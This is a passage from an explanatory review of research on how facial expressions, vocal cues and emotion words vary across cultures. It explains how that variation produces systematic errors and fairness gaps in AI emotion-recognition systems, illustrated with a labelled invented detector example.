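In all these experiments, the researchers chose the faces. The psychologist Rachael Jack and colleagues wanted to find out which faces people had in mind. *Combining GAN with reverse correlation to construct personalized facial expressions* describes their 2012 study, which used 4,800 animations of a computer-drawn face moving at random. Observers sorted each animation into one of the six basic emotions. If someone answered "anger" more often when the brows came down, the researchers inferred that lowered brows were part of that person's idea of anger. Repeating this for every movement produced a model of the expression that person expected. This technique is called reverse correlation.

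According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, the European observers' six expressions had largely separate sets of movements, while the Chinese observers' expressions overlapped. The Europeans relied more on the mouth and the Chinese more on the eyes. According to the study's abstract, quoted in MindBlog's *Universality of facial expressions of emotion challenged* (2012), the eastern observers judged an emotion's intensity from the way the eyes moved.

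Disa Sauter and Frank Eisner objected in a letter that the similarities between cultures outweigh the differences. Jack, Garrod and colleagues (2013) responded with *Reply to Sauter and Eisner*, whose subtitle states the opposite conclusion. The dispute is partly about what counts as a large difference, which the data alone can't settle. Jack's team had also made observers use six categories from Western research, so some of the overlap in the Chinese results may show only that those categories fitted badly. Later work, described in *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, modelled more than 60 emotions in Western Europeans and East Asians and found four patterns of facial movement that the two cultures shared, fewer than Ekman's six.

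The 2012 study had only 15 observers in each group, which is very few people to represent "East" and "West". Reports of the study also describe these 30 people differently. One account calls them European and Chinese, which refers to where people come from, while another calls them Western Caucasian and East Asian, which refers mostly to ancestry.

### Why people read their own group better

In 2002 the psychologists Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady pooled studies in which people had judged emotions across cultures. People did better than chance with every group, but they were more accurate when the person expressing the emotion shared their nationality, ethnicity or region. This in-group advantage is evidence that expressions are not wholly universal. It was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other, which suggests that people learn to read unfamiliar expressions.

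Matsumoto objected that many of the pooled studies could not support this conclusion. If American models posed more strongly than Japanese ones, for example, both American and Japanese judges would read the American faces more accurately. In a study with only American judges, the clearer photographs would look like an in-group advantage. He argued that a fair test needs a balanced design, in which each group judges both groups' faces. He also wanted the faces from both groups to show the same muscle movements at the same strength, so that the only difference was who was making them.

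Elfenbein and Ambady agreed that balanced designs are valuable, but not that every model should make the same facial movements. They replied that if each culture has its own slightly different style of expression, making every model copy the same movements removes the source of the in-group advantage. Their pooled results gave this some support, because people read other cultures' faces more accurately when the models had imitated a set expression than when they had posed freely. Matsumoto's design tests whether people read the same movement better on a face from their own group, while Elfenbein and Ambady's tests whether people read their own group's expressive habits better. The second is closer to what happens when an annotator labels the expressions of strangers from another country.

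Elfenbein and Ambady later compared these styles to dialects. *Vocal communication across cultures*, which reviews evidence of the same effect in voices, explains that small differences build up within a group whose members interact, and that these differences grow with the distance between groups. It adds that there must be a limit, since a frown is unlikely ever to mean what a smile does. The dialect theory is therefore consistent with both the Fore's success with American faces and people's better scores with their own group. It has more difficulty with the Trobriand gasp, which seems too large a difference to be a matter of accent.

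### How often the face matches the feeling

Even if everyone in the world agreed that a smile looks happy, people who smile might often not feel happy. To test this, researchers must provoke an emotion, or catch one as it happens, and record both the face and some independent evidence of the feeling, usually a self-report.

Barrett and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 47 such studies with 3,599 participants. On average, the predicted expression appeared in about 19% of the emotional events. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) updated the analysis. The average effect size for an emotion and its full expression occurring together was 0.13, or 0.23 when partial expressions counted. The correlation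 in strength was 0.30. Disgust was the most closely linked to its predicted expression, and surprise the least. The paper concludes that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They calculated that the link between emotions and the predicted facial signals was up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology. It was also stronger than 76% of the pooled results published in that field and in personality research.

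Both sides have a point because they judge the number for different purposes. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable support for a theory that emotions influence faces. But if both measures follow a bell curve, a person who shows an expression more strongly than average also feels the emotion more strongly than average only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That helps an agent very little when it must judge one customer from one face. The 2025 review *Faking It Isn't Making It* likewise describes the relationship as better than chance but "weak and variable".

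Researchers know even less about how often each expression appears without its emotion, because most studies don't report it. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, the kind with raised cheeks. Interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than how happy a winner said he was, which fits Fridlund's view that people aim their expressions at others.

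Posed faces exaggerate the link between expression and emotion. According to Barrett and colleagues, people asked to pose an emotion come closer to the textbook expression than people who actually feel it, possibly because they pose the face they believe they make. But *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of professionals responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Observers also judged the emotions differently when they read the scenario than when they saw the face alone.

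The link between feeling and expression can be much stronger in some conditions. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions in competitive tennis matches* compared players' feelings and expressions from point to point. The correlation was 0.58 for positive emotions after won points and 0.64 for negative emotions after lost points. The study compared each player only with himself or herself, which removes the differences between expressive and reserved people that weaken most other results. The figures also cover only broadly good and bad feelings, in a situation where the cause is clear. A customer service agent, by contrast, usually meets a stranger once, and the stranger's emotion is often mild.

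The largest study to compare felt emotion and expression across cultures again has ties to Hume AI, as well as to Google. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) draws on 45,231 facial reactions to short videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan, who also reported how they felt. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of the reported feelings. Many movements differed in intensity between Japan and the western regions but accompanied similar feelings in both, as one would expect if people share the expressions and each culture's display rules change their strength.

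That is the best evidence so far that faces carry information about feelings in more than one culture. It doesn't establish how often the reading would be right for one person, since individuals reacted to the same video in very different ways. All three regions are also wealthy and share much of their media. Barrett and colleagues looked for studies that had measured spontaneous facial expressions during emotional events in small, remote societies and found none. Researchers had asked the Fore, the Himba and the Trobrianders what they saw in other people's faces, and had asked the Fore to pose expressions of their own, but nobody had systematically measured what their faces do when they are angry or afraid.

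Most of these findings fit a position between the two camps. People in distant places partly agree on what some expressions mean, most clearly the smile, and agree much less about the scowl, the gasp and the wrinkled nose. Each of these expressions is only weakly linked to a feeling on average, and the link depends on the person, the situation and who else is present. When the researchers in the Trobriand Islands asked the adolescents to choose the face of someone making a friendly invitation, two-thirds chose the smile. So the bank's assistant can reasonably treat its customer's smile as friendly, wherever she grew up, but it has much less reason to conclude that she is pleased.

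## Do voices and emotion words vary across cultures too?

Many assistants never see the user's face. If the bank customer phones, the assistant has only her voice and her words, and if she types, it has only her words. A voice might even be a better guide than a face. In *Vocal communication across cultures*, Gregory Bryant expects vocal signals to vary less than facial ones, because a sound can act on the listener directly, as when a loud noise makes someone jump. He also expects fear to affect the voice in similar ways whatever language the speaker grew up with. But each language also uses pitch and timing in its own way, and words for feelings may not match across languages.

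### Emotion in foreign speech

The broadest evidence comes from *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021), which pooled 37 studies in which listeners from 44 cultures judged voices from 26. A "culture" was either a country or a language group. Listeners recognised a wide variety of emotions in foreign voices better than chance. They were more accurate with voices from their own culture, the same in-group advantage that Elfenbein and Ambady had found earlier. Accuracy fell and the advantage grew with the distance between the two cultures, which Laukka and Elfenbein measured using Hofstede's national scores.

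How much better listeners do than guessing varies widely between tests. In *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, Canadian and Chinese listeners identified about 60% of emotions in speech, where guessing would give 20%. Liang, van Hout and van Heuven (2026), in *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures*, used a harder test. Eight Dutch and eight Korean actors each recorded a meaningless sentence in eight emotions, so the words gave no clue to the emotion. Dutch listeners identified 47% of the Dutch recordings and 38% of the Korean ones correctly. Korean listeners identified 43% of the Korean recordings and 36% of the Dutch ones. On average, listeners scored about eight percentage points lower on foreign voices, but they missed more than half of the emotions even in their own language.

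It is hard to say how much of the drop in accuracy across cultures comes from culture and how much from language. Scherer, Banse and Wallbott, in *Emotion Inferences From Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures*, used speech samples with no real words. Accuracy still generally fell the less the listeners' language resembled German, the speakers' language. Listeners in every country made similar mistakes, which suggests that they shared some rules for interpreting a voice, but they seem to have learned other rules along with their language.

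*Cultural in-group advantage* tested how well 234 African American, European American, African and European students recognized emotions in African American and European American faces and voices. Students were sometimes better at recognizing emotions expressed by people of their own culture. An advantage for their own race was less common.

### Laughs, sighs and screams

Researchers can remove most of the influence of language by studying sounds without speech. *Universal vocal signals of emotion* (Sauter, Eisner and colleagues, including Ekman, 2009) compared 25 British listeners with 29 Himba. Each participant heard a short story about someone in an emotional situation, said how that person felt, and then chose which of two sounds the person would make. The British listeners matched sounds to all nine emotions better than chance. The Himba did so for amusement, anger, disgust, fear, sadness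 and surprise, but not for achievement, relief or sensual pleasure.

The fuller version, *Cross-cultural recognition of basic emotions through nonverbal emotional vocalizations* (2010), also tested British listeners on Himba sounds, and they too recognised the basic emotions. Listeners recognised most positive emotions only in sounds from their own culture. The researchers suggested that people use positive sounds to bond with their own group and have less reason to make them clear to outsiders. If so, an assistant could easily miss a foreign customer's sigh of relief when her transfer arrives.

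Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*, repeated the comparison but asked listeners to name the feeling themselves. They played sounds made by English speakers to 24 Himba and 24 visitors to the Boston Museum of Science. For laughter, 79% of the Himba answers and 69% of the American ones named amusement or something close to it. The Himba also called screams fearful, but they used "fear" for many other sounds too. For the remaining seven emotions, the Himba gave the expected answer less than 5% of the time.

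The Himba were better at judging whether a sound was pleasant or unpleasant than at judging its arousal. On pleasantness, 50% of their answers fit, against 75% for the Americans. On arousal, the figures were 37% and 73%. In a second experiment, 37 other Himba matched sounds to stories. They did better than chance only when the two sounds differed in pleasantness but not in arousal, scoring 61% where chance was 50%. Strangely, they did no better than chance when the sounds differed in both, which should have been easier.

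The two teams then argued about the stories. Sauter's team had replayed each story until the participant could explain the intended emotion, and considered this check crucial. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2015) replied that the check probably taught the Himba the Western categories just before testing them. Bryant sides with Sauter's team, because people who haven't understood a story can't give evidence for or against universality. He also criticises the sounds Gendron's team used. Some were English exclamations such as "woohoo", and even the American listeners recognised triumph only 5% of the time. If the Himba had been learning the categories during the session, their scores should have risen, but as of 2022 Bryant knew of nobody who had checked.

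Both teams found that the Himba recognised laughter. Beyond that, the safest conclusion is that they could partly tell pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones, because the evidence for finer distinctions depends on how much help the experimenters gave.

Hume AI has published a much larger study, similar in design to its work on faces. The researchers had 4,031 people in China, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela imitate short wordless sounds and judge their emotional meaning. Using a neural network trained on the results, they identified 24 kinds of sound with distinct meanings, which were 79% preserved across the five countries. Hume AI has a commercial interest here too, and the 79% figure again covers only perceived emotion.

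Laughter is the sound that crosses cultures best, but it is still ambiguous. When researchers played 36 laughs by English-speaking women to 884 people in 21 societies, listeners could tell real laughs from fake ones only 56% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So people nearly everywhere may recognise a laugh and still not know whether the laugher is amused, which is the same problem the MIT students' smiles posed. Distance also affects accuracy. In *Recognition of emotions in German laughter across cultures*, listeners from Poland and the United Kingdom were on average 6% more accurate than those from India and Hong Kong.

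Display rules also apply to wordless sounds. Kamiloğlu, Manokara and colleagues (2024), in *When to Laugh, When to Cry*, asked 1,120 people in the United States, Türkiye, China and the Netherlands how appropriate their community would find ten sounds in different social settings. Laughs, sighs and cries ranked highest in all four countries, and roars and moans were among the lowest. Screams were less acceptable in China than elsewhere. The gap in acceptability between private and public places was widest in China, but the gap between close and distant company was widest in the Netherlands, so the countries can't be ranked simply from open to reserved. The differences between countries were mostly small.

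### What else pitch and pauses can mean

Emotion software often relies on pitch, loudness, pauses and rhythm, but speakers also use these for purposes unrelated to emotion. Mandarin speakers, for example, use pitch to distinguish words.

Differences in how English and French speakers use pitch could mislead a program. Suppose a calm customer asks her bank to check her own account, not her husband's. In English she raises her pitch on "my". According to Bryant's review, English and German speakers use pitch for emphasis, while French speakers lengthen the word they want to emphasise and use pitch to mark word boundaries. A French customer's request may contain several pitch peaks even though she is stressing nothing. A program that has learned from English calls that frequent peaks mean insistence, and that insistent callers tend to be irritated, will overestimate her irritation. It may also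 misclassify her as hesitant when she lengthens a word to stress it.

Dialects of one language can cause the same trouble. Many Australians end statements on a rising pitch, which listeners elsewhere may hear as doubt. Norms for pausing and interrupting also vary by place. The linguist Deborah Tannen recorded a Thanksgiving dinner in California at which the guests from New York talked over one another to show interest. Other guests, who were used to waiting for a pause, found it hard to join in. A voice agent would misjudge the New Yorkers if it treated interruption as impatience, and the other guests if it treated silence as calm.

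Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri, in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions*, measured how much the link between sound and emotion varies across cultures and individuals. They gathered 3,252 minutes of emotional speech by 432 people from existing collections and reduced each recording to seven numbers, for features such as loudness, voice quality and tempo. For each emotion, their model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results and a constant. It then picks the emotion with the highest total. In their worked example, a Kenyan man's loudness contributes 4.8 points to an anger score of 6.6. The weight on loudness starts from a value common to all speakers, and the model adjusts it for his country, his sex and his own voice.

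Models that included those adjustments fitted the data better than a model with only the common weights, which suggests that anger does not sound the same everywhere. Differences between individuals, cultures and sexes contributed more to the predictions than the shared pattern did. The weight of loudness for anger was consistent within each collection, but the estimates from different collections rarely overlapped. Some of that variation may come from differences in microphones and in the instructions given to speakers, rather than from culture.

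The seven numbers were also of little use for identifying the emotion in a single recording. On speakers who were not in its training data, a standard classifier identified 25.5% of the emotions on average, compared with about 14% for guessing among the seven categories.

### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

A company that works in several countries has to translate the emotion words its annotators use as labels. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, tested whether such translations mean the same thing. They looked for cases where a language uses one word for two ideas, which often happens when speakers see the ideas as similar. For example, the Persian word *ænduh* covers both grief and regret, while a word in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, covers both grief and anxiety.

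The researchers collected such cases for 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages. For each of 20 language families, they drew a network linking concepts that shared a word and identified clusters of closely linked concepts. They then scored how similar the clusters were between pairs of families, where 1 means identical and 0 means no more similar than chance would produce. The average for emotions was 0.09, or 0.22 when the researchers kept only the pairs that agreed more than chance. Colour words, used for comparison, scored 0.35 and 0.41 respectively. Families that lived closer together had more similar clusters, as one would expect if people inherit and borrow ideas about emotion.

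A company whose classifier outputs "anger", "fear" and "sadness" might hire annotators in Thailand and Vietnam to label local calls. One translator puts the three words into each language, and another translates them back into English as a check. The words come back unchanged because dictionaries pair each English word with its translation. But when a caller is anxious about a missing transfer, the annotators have no label for anxiety.

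Jackson and colleagues found that anxiety was closely related to fear in the Tai-Kadai language family, which includes Thai, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic family, which includes Vietnamese. The Thai annotators might therefore choose "fear" and the Vietnamese annotators "sadness". The company would conclude that Vietnamese callers are sadder, although both callers felt the same. This is why Bryant treats translating back as only the minimum check. He would also want to know whether the translated question leads people in each country to do the same thing.

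The example assumes that each language follows its family, which may not be true. Using one word for two ideas also doesn't prove that speakers confuse them. English speakers, for example, say "sorry" both to apologise and to sympathise without confusing the two.

Jackson and colleagues also found that, in every language family they could analyse, either pleasantness or physical activation best predicted which emotions clustered together. Only 200 people, recruited online, rated the concepts, but the result fits with the Himba's partial success at telling pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones. It is a reason to ask annotators to rate valence and arousal instead of choosing emotion categories.

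Rating scales still need calibrating for each country. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Processing of Non-Verbal Affective Vocalizations*, Japanese listeners rated angry sounds as less negative than Canadian listeners did, and sounds of pleasure as less positive. A Japanese annotator would therefore give the same recording of anger or pleasure a milder score. Ratings of happy and sad sounds did not differ significantly, so a single correction for all emotions would not work.

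### How the evidence compares with that on faces

Voices are practical to study because software can measure the pitch and loudness of a recording without anyone first deciding what the sound means, but the evidence is thinner. *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition* notes that Elfenbein and Ambady's 2002 meta-analysis already covered 97 studies, whereas Laukka and Elfenbein had 37 on the voice almost 20 years later. According to Bryant, very few of those 37 involved societies outside the rich, industrialised West, and hardly anyone had compared how people in different cultures produce emotional sounds. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri have since begun to fill that gap.

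The bigger weakness is that these voice studies don't measure what speakers felt. Studies of faces have at least compared expressions with what people reported feeling. The Himba experiments and the Dutch and Korean recordings instead tested whether listeners could identify the emotion a speaker meant to convey. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri also modelled intended emotion and left open whether the speakers felt it. The bank customer means to sound cheerful when she says it's no trouble, so a listener who scored perfectly on such a test would conclude that she is cheerful.

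## How does cultural variation become systematic error in an AI system?

An emotion-reading system makes systematic errors when it repeatedly misjudges the same people in the same way. These errors don't cancel out over many users or conversations. Cultural variation can cause them when developers choose whom to record, whether to use actors, who labels the recordings and which labels to offer. Any of these choices can make one population's habits of expressing or interpreting emotion the standard for judging everyone.

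### Whose faces and voices the system learns from

*Faces of Fairness* (2025) found that White faces made up over half of the samples across several widely used face datasets, while people under 16 or over 54 made up less than 5%. *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (2025) also found that Caucasian faces predominated, although some datasets were more diverse. Speech datasets can be narrower still. According to *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, the RAVDESS dataset contains recordings of 24 professional actors in Toronto, aged 21 to 33 and 20 of them Caucasian, speaking two sentences in a neutral North American accent.

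Some researchers use perceived race as a stand-in for culture, although it is a poor indicator of the display rules people learned. *Beyond Universality* (2026) presents a collection of face videos meant to cover several cultures, but the researchers assigned people to cultures by appearance. Two annotators and a face-analysis program each sorted the person in a clip into one of four "cultural" categories (Caucasian, East Asian, South Asian or African), and the researchers kept the clip if two of the three agreed. A classifier they then trained to tell the groups apart was right 88% of the time, but this only confirms that the groups look different.

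The way researchers collect faces probably favours people who show emotion openly. Many recent datasets come from internet searches for emotion words, and a search for "frustrated" is unlikely to return a woman who is smiling politely through her frustration. *Beyond Universality* also excluded clips on which its annotators disagreed. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but restrained expressions are more likely than open ones to divide annotators, so the rule may remove the people whose emotions are hardest for a system to read.

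Many internet pictures are also posed. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) examined about 380 images each from AffectNet and RAF-DB, two popular datasets that supposedly show faces "in the wild". They judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed. The percentages are rough, partly because Khan and Stinson counted a smile without raised cheeks as posed, although the MIT students' smiles suggest that raised cheeks are a poor test of sincerity. For other expressions they relied on clues such as a famous actor, a plain background or studio lighting. The percentages also don't describe the full datasets, where happy faces dominate, because the samples had equal numbers of each emotion.

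Posed faces exaggerate the link between expression and emotion, so a classifier trained on them is poorly prepared for its users' milder and more mixed expressions.

### What the actor meant and what the raters saw

When researchers record actors, they know which emotion each actor was trying to convey, so they can measure how often other people recognise it. *CREMA-D* (Cao, Cooper and colleagues, 2014) contains 7,442 clips of 91 actors speaking in a neutral tone or in one of five emotions. The actors were 20 to 74 years old, included African American, Asian, Caucasian and Hispanic people, and spoke 12 fixed sentences, according to the catalogue entry *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*. The 2,443 people who judged the clips recognised the intended emotion 40.9% of the time from the voice alone, 58.2% from the face alone and 63.6% from both together.

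*CHUCKLE* (Singh, Cao and Liu, 2025) compared each clip's intended emotion with the emotion its raters perceived. The table gives the percentage of clips in which the two matched.

| Intended emotion | Voice only | Face only | Voice and face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 60.6 | 65.4 | 74.7 |
| Disgust | 30.0 | 63.4 | 74.4 |
| Fear | 32.0 | 51.6 | 64.8 |
| Happiness | 26.0 | 95.6 | 94.8 |
| Neutral | 95.7 | 91.8 | 95.7 |
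| Sadness | 16.4 | 33.4 | 32.3 |
| All clips | 41.6 | 64.3 | 72.2 |

The "correct" label for a clip depends on whether the actor or the raters supplied it, and on what the raters could see. *Stimulus Modality Matters* (2024) points out that most research on emotion in speech has used labels from people who could see and hear the speaker. If those raters mark a clip as happy because the actor is grinning, a model that gets only the sound is expected to detect happiness that most listeners couldn't hear in the voice.

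In 3,699 of the 7,442 clips, the raters clearly agreed on an emotion that the actor did not intend. (This count seems to come from the voice-only ratings, because the clear matches make up the same 41.6% as in the table.) When Singh and colleagues compared orders for training a neural network on the clips, the best order put these clear mismatches early, right after the clear matches, though it improved accuracy by at most 3%. They suggest that strong agreement gives the network a consistent signal even when it contradicts the actor's intention. If so, training won't remove a misreading that most annotators share, because a network can learn it quite easily.

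As with the social media posts, pooling several people's votes can't correct a mistake that they share. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,902 clips of acted Italian speech, each with votes from five listeners. Single votes matched the intended emotion 66.4% of the time, while the most common of the five answers matched it in 79.1% of clips. For CREMA-D's voices, the figures for single raters (40.9%) and pooled ratings (41.6%) are almost the same. These two figures come from different papers, but the comparison suggests that the raters were mostly making the same mistakes.

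Neither label in CREMA-D records what anyone felt, because the actors were following instructions. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' ratings of podcasts and tested them against English speakers' ratings of their own feelings, made just after an unscripted monologue. On their measure of agreement, 1 is perfect and 0 means none. For arousal, a model that analysed the voice scored 0.48 against outside observers but 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. For valence, most of the models scored about 0.3 against the speakers' ratings.

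The human observers did no better, with agreement of about zero for arousal and 0.30 for valence. The models had learned to reproduce the observers' judgements, so they missed what the observers missed. Valence was much easier to judge when people talked about things that mattered to them, with a best score of 0.8. However, El-Tawil and colleagues let a language model decide which topics mattered.

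### The annotators and their list of words

Emotion labels also shift with the annotator's age, sex and cultural distance from the speaker, according to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems. Models learn these shifts because the labels serve as their "ground truth". For *CULEMO* (2025), at least five native speakers in each of several countries labelled the same 400 events. The majority's answers depended on the country, and India's differed from the rest.

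Groups within one country can also disagree. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) collected emotion labels for texts in general American English and in African American Vernacular English, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Agreement among the annotators was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and the labels differed depending on whether the annotators belonged to the community. The researchers chose to treat community members' labels as correct. With labels from a mixed panel, the same model could have received a different score.

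*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that annotators came closer to an author's own label when they shared demographic traits with the author, which suggests that familiarity with the author's background helps.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) is the study closest to the bank customer's case. In it, 179 people chatted in written Dutch with what seemed to be an automated customer-service agent. Hidden human operators wrote the replies and steered some conversations towards a bad ending, for example by misunderstanding or refusing to help. Participants later labelled their own emotions in their first conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same messages.

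Agreement between customers and outsiders averaged 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When either side marked a message as annoyed, the other side agreed only about 15% of the time, and outsiders read some of the annoyed messages as neutral. Outsiders made the opposite mistake with gratitude. In 56% of the cases where either side marked it, only the outsider did. Labat and colleagues suspect that outsiders relied on phrases such as "thank you". If so, outsiders would overestimate gratitude most where people learn to thank staff whatever happens.

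Annotators can choose only from the emotion labels they are given, and these labels fit some groups' feelings less well than others'. Most face datasets offer the six basic emotions plus neutral, which leaves out annoyance and embarrassment. Embarrassment appears 326 times in the Japanese texts of *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compared with an average of about 207 across languages. An annotator without that label would have to choose something like fear or neutral. *CULEMO* has a guilt label that also covers shame, although the shame that Akan norms approve of need not involve guilt. In the customer-service study, customers sometimes said that the label they needed was missing, but the outsiders never did.

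### What counts as neutral

People tend to call a face or voice neutral when it matches what they are used to. RAVDESS treats its Toronto actors' neutral and calm sentences as the baseline. A speaker from a community where people normally talk more loudly would sound excited or angry against that baseline, because loudness is one of the main cues to anger. Someone from a quieter community could be angry and still sound neutral.

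Neutral can also become the default answer for anything a model can't identify. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models*, gave all the CREMA-D clips to two multimodal models from 2025, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n, and asked for the dominant emotion. The models' errors clustered around neutral. When the researchers removed neutral from the list of options, Qwen2.5-Omni most often fell back on happy. Given both the voice and the face, the models made much the same errors as with the face alone. Such a model might therefore judge a customer with a composed face and a strained voice almost entirely by her face.

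Classifiers also make the opposite error. Khan and Stinson found that when classifiers reported a negative emotion, the face was more often actually neutral if observers had labelled the person as something other than white.

### A score becomes a fact

A classifier usually gives each label a score, and the scores add up to 1. Developers then keep the highest-scoring label or have the system act when a score passes a threshold. Giordano and colleagues describe how choosing a single label discards disagreement between listeners. If three of five listeners hear joy in a clip and two hear surprise, the clip is usually labeled "joy". When two emotions tie, the researchers' software picks whichever comes first in its list, and 145 of the 1,380 clips in their test set were ties.

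Giordano and colleagues also trained models on the full set of votes. These models identified the emotion with the most votes about as well as models trained on single labels, but their scores followed the listeners' disagreements more closely, especially for ambiguous clips. An agent could use such scores to decide when to hold back. An agent that receives only the word "joy" will respond the same way whether the listeners all agreed or were divided.

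Even a score that perfectly matches the annotators' votes is easy to misread. A 90% score for "content" means that about nine in ten annotators would call the bank customer content, not that there is a 90% chance she is.

### An invented example

Auditors judge whether a detector treats groups fairly by comparing its errors in each group. Sensitivity is the share of people with a given state whom the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of people without that state whom it flags. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro define equal opportunity as equal sensitivity across groups, and equalized odds as equal sensitivity and equal false-alarm rates. Their usual example is lending, where people who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan in every group. For an agent that passes frustrated customers to a human, equal opportunity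 means that frustrated customers in every group have the same chance of reaching one.

In this invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 users, of whom 200 are frustrated. In group A, 80% of frustrated users show it openly, compared with 40% in group B. In both groups, the detector flags 90% of the users who openly show frustration and 10% of everyone else.

In group A, the detector catches 144 of the 160 people who show their frustration and, by luck, 4 of the 40 who hide it, for a total of 148. In group B, it catches 72 of the 80 who show their frustration and 12 of the 120 who hide it, for a total of 84. In each group, it also wrongly flags 80 of the 800 people who aren't frustrated.

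Group C is like group A except that its ordinary speech is louder. The detector finds 148 frustrated people, as in group A, but also flags 25% of the calm people as frustrated.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated people found | 148 | 84 | 148 |
| Frustrated people missed | 52 | 116 | 52 |
| False alarms | 80 | 80 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 74% | 42% | 74% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 25% |
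| Share of alarms that are right | 65% | 51% | 43% |

The detector recognizes displays equally well in groups A and B, yet it misses more than twice as many frustrated people in B. It satisfies equal opportunity for groups A and C, but a calm member of C is two and a half times as likely as a calm member of A to set off a false alarm. An auditor who checked only sensitivity would overlook this difference.

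An auditor who relied on annotators would also miss the problem in group B. Suppose the annotators count as frustrated only the people who show it openly. By their count, group A has 160 frustrated people and group B has 80. The detector flags 90% of these people in both groups and 10% of everyone else, so it satisfies equalized odds. The company might even report that group B's customers are half as likely to be frustrated as group A's.

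Hardt and colleagues' fairness measures use only the true outcome, the prediction and the person's group, so they can't show that the data labeled "true outcome" records something else.

### What balanced data cannot repair

The obvious way to help a group that the system serves badly is to record more people from it. This could work for group C, where the detector's baseline for calm speech is wrong and recordings of calm people from the group would correct it.

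For group B the arithmetic is less kind. Let *s* be the share of frustrated people who show it openly, *h* the detector's hit rate on open displays and *f* its firing rate on everyone else. Then

sensitivity = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

If *h* and *f* are the same in both groups, the gap in sensitivity is the difference in *s* multiplied by (*h* − *f*). Here that is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, the 32 points between 74% and 42%. The formula doesn't include the number of recordings from each group. More data might raise *h* and lower *f*, but that would widen the gap. A detector that read every display perfectly would find 160 frustrated people in group A (80%) and 80 in group B (40%), a gap of 40 points. Its sensitivity in group B would fall from 42% to 40% because it would no longer flag anyone by luck.

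In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) explain differences in a model's error between groups by splitting each group's error into bias, variance and noise. Bias arises when the type of model doesn't suit the group's pattern, and variance arises from which examples the model happened to learn from. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same information. More examples reduce the variance, so the group's error falls, but only to a level that includes the noise.

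In the invented example, the best possible model that reads only displays would label everyone without an open display "not frustrated". It would be wrong about 40 of the 1,000 people in group A (4%) and 120 of the 1,000 in group B (12%). Collecting more recordings would not lower these minimum error rates. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can have equal errors across them unless it gets additional information or does worse than the best possible model for at least one group.

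Developers can still make the detector find as many frustrated people in group B as in group A. Hardt and colleagues' method for correcting a finished detector can change some of its answers at random. If it flagged a random 55% of the group B members the detector had not flagged, the total number of frustrated people found in group B would reach 148, the same as in group A, as equal opportunity requires. But false alarms in group B would rise from 80 to about 477.

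A dataset can also be lopsided when it has an equal number of people from each group. A collection with all 1,000 members of groups A and B has 160 openly frustrated people from A and only 80 from B, so a model could learn that people who look like group B are rarely frustrated. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) tested this sort of effect by deliberately skewing AffectNet and training a network on each version. The bias carried over into the network's predictions more strongly when they tied particular emotions to a gender or perceived race than when they included fewer people from a group. They caution that their measures may be less sensitive to under-representation.

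If a detector did learn this about group B, its hit rate for that group would fall below 90%, and the group would fare even worse than in the example. Adding more training images of openly frustrated people from group B could correct that, but it would not help the 120 people who hide their frustration.

The example assumes that a hidden feeling leaves no trace, which is probably too strict. The timing of the MIT students' smiles seemed to reveal some of their hidden feelings. Developers might recover some masked feelings by making more detailed recordings and having people label their own emotions. Where the face and voice carry no sign of a feeling, Chen and colleagues propose measuring something else. The bank's assistant already has a useful clue, because it has asked the customer for the same reference number three times.

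## What do tests of current systems show?

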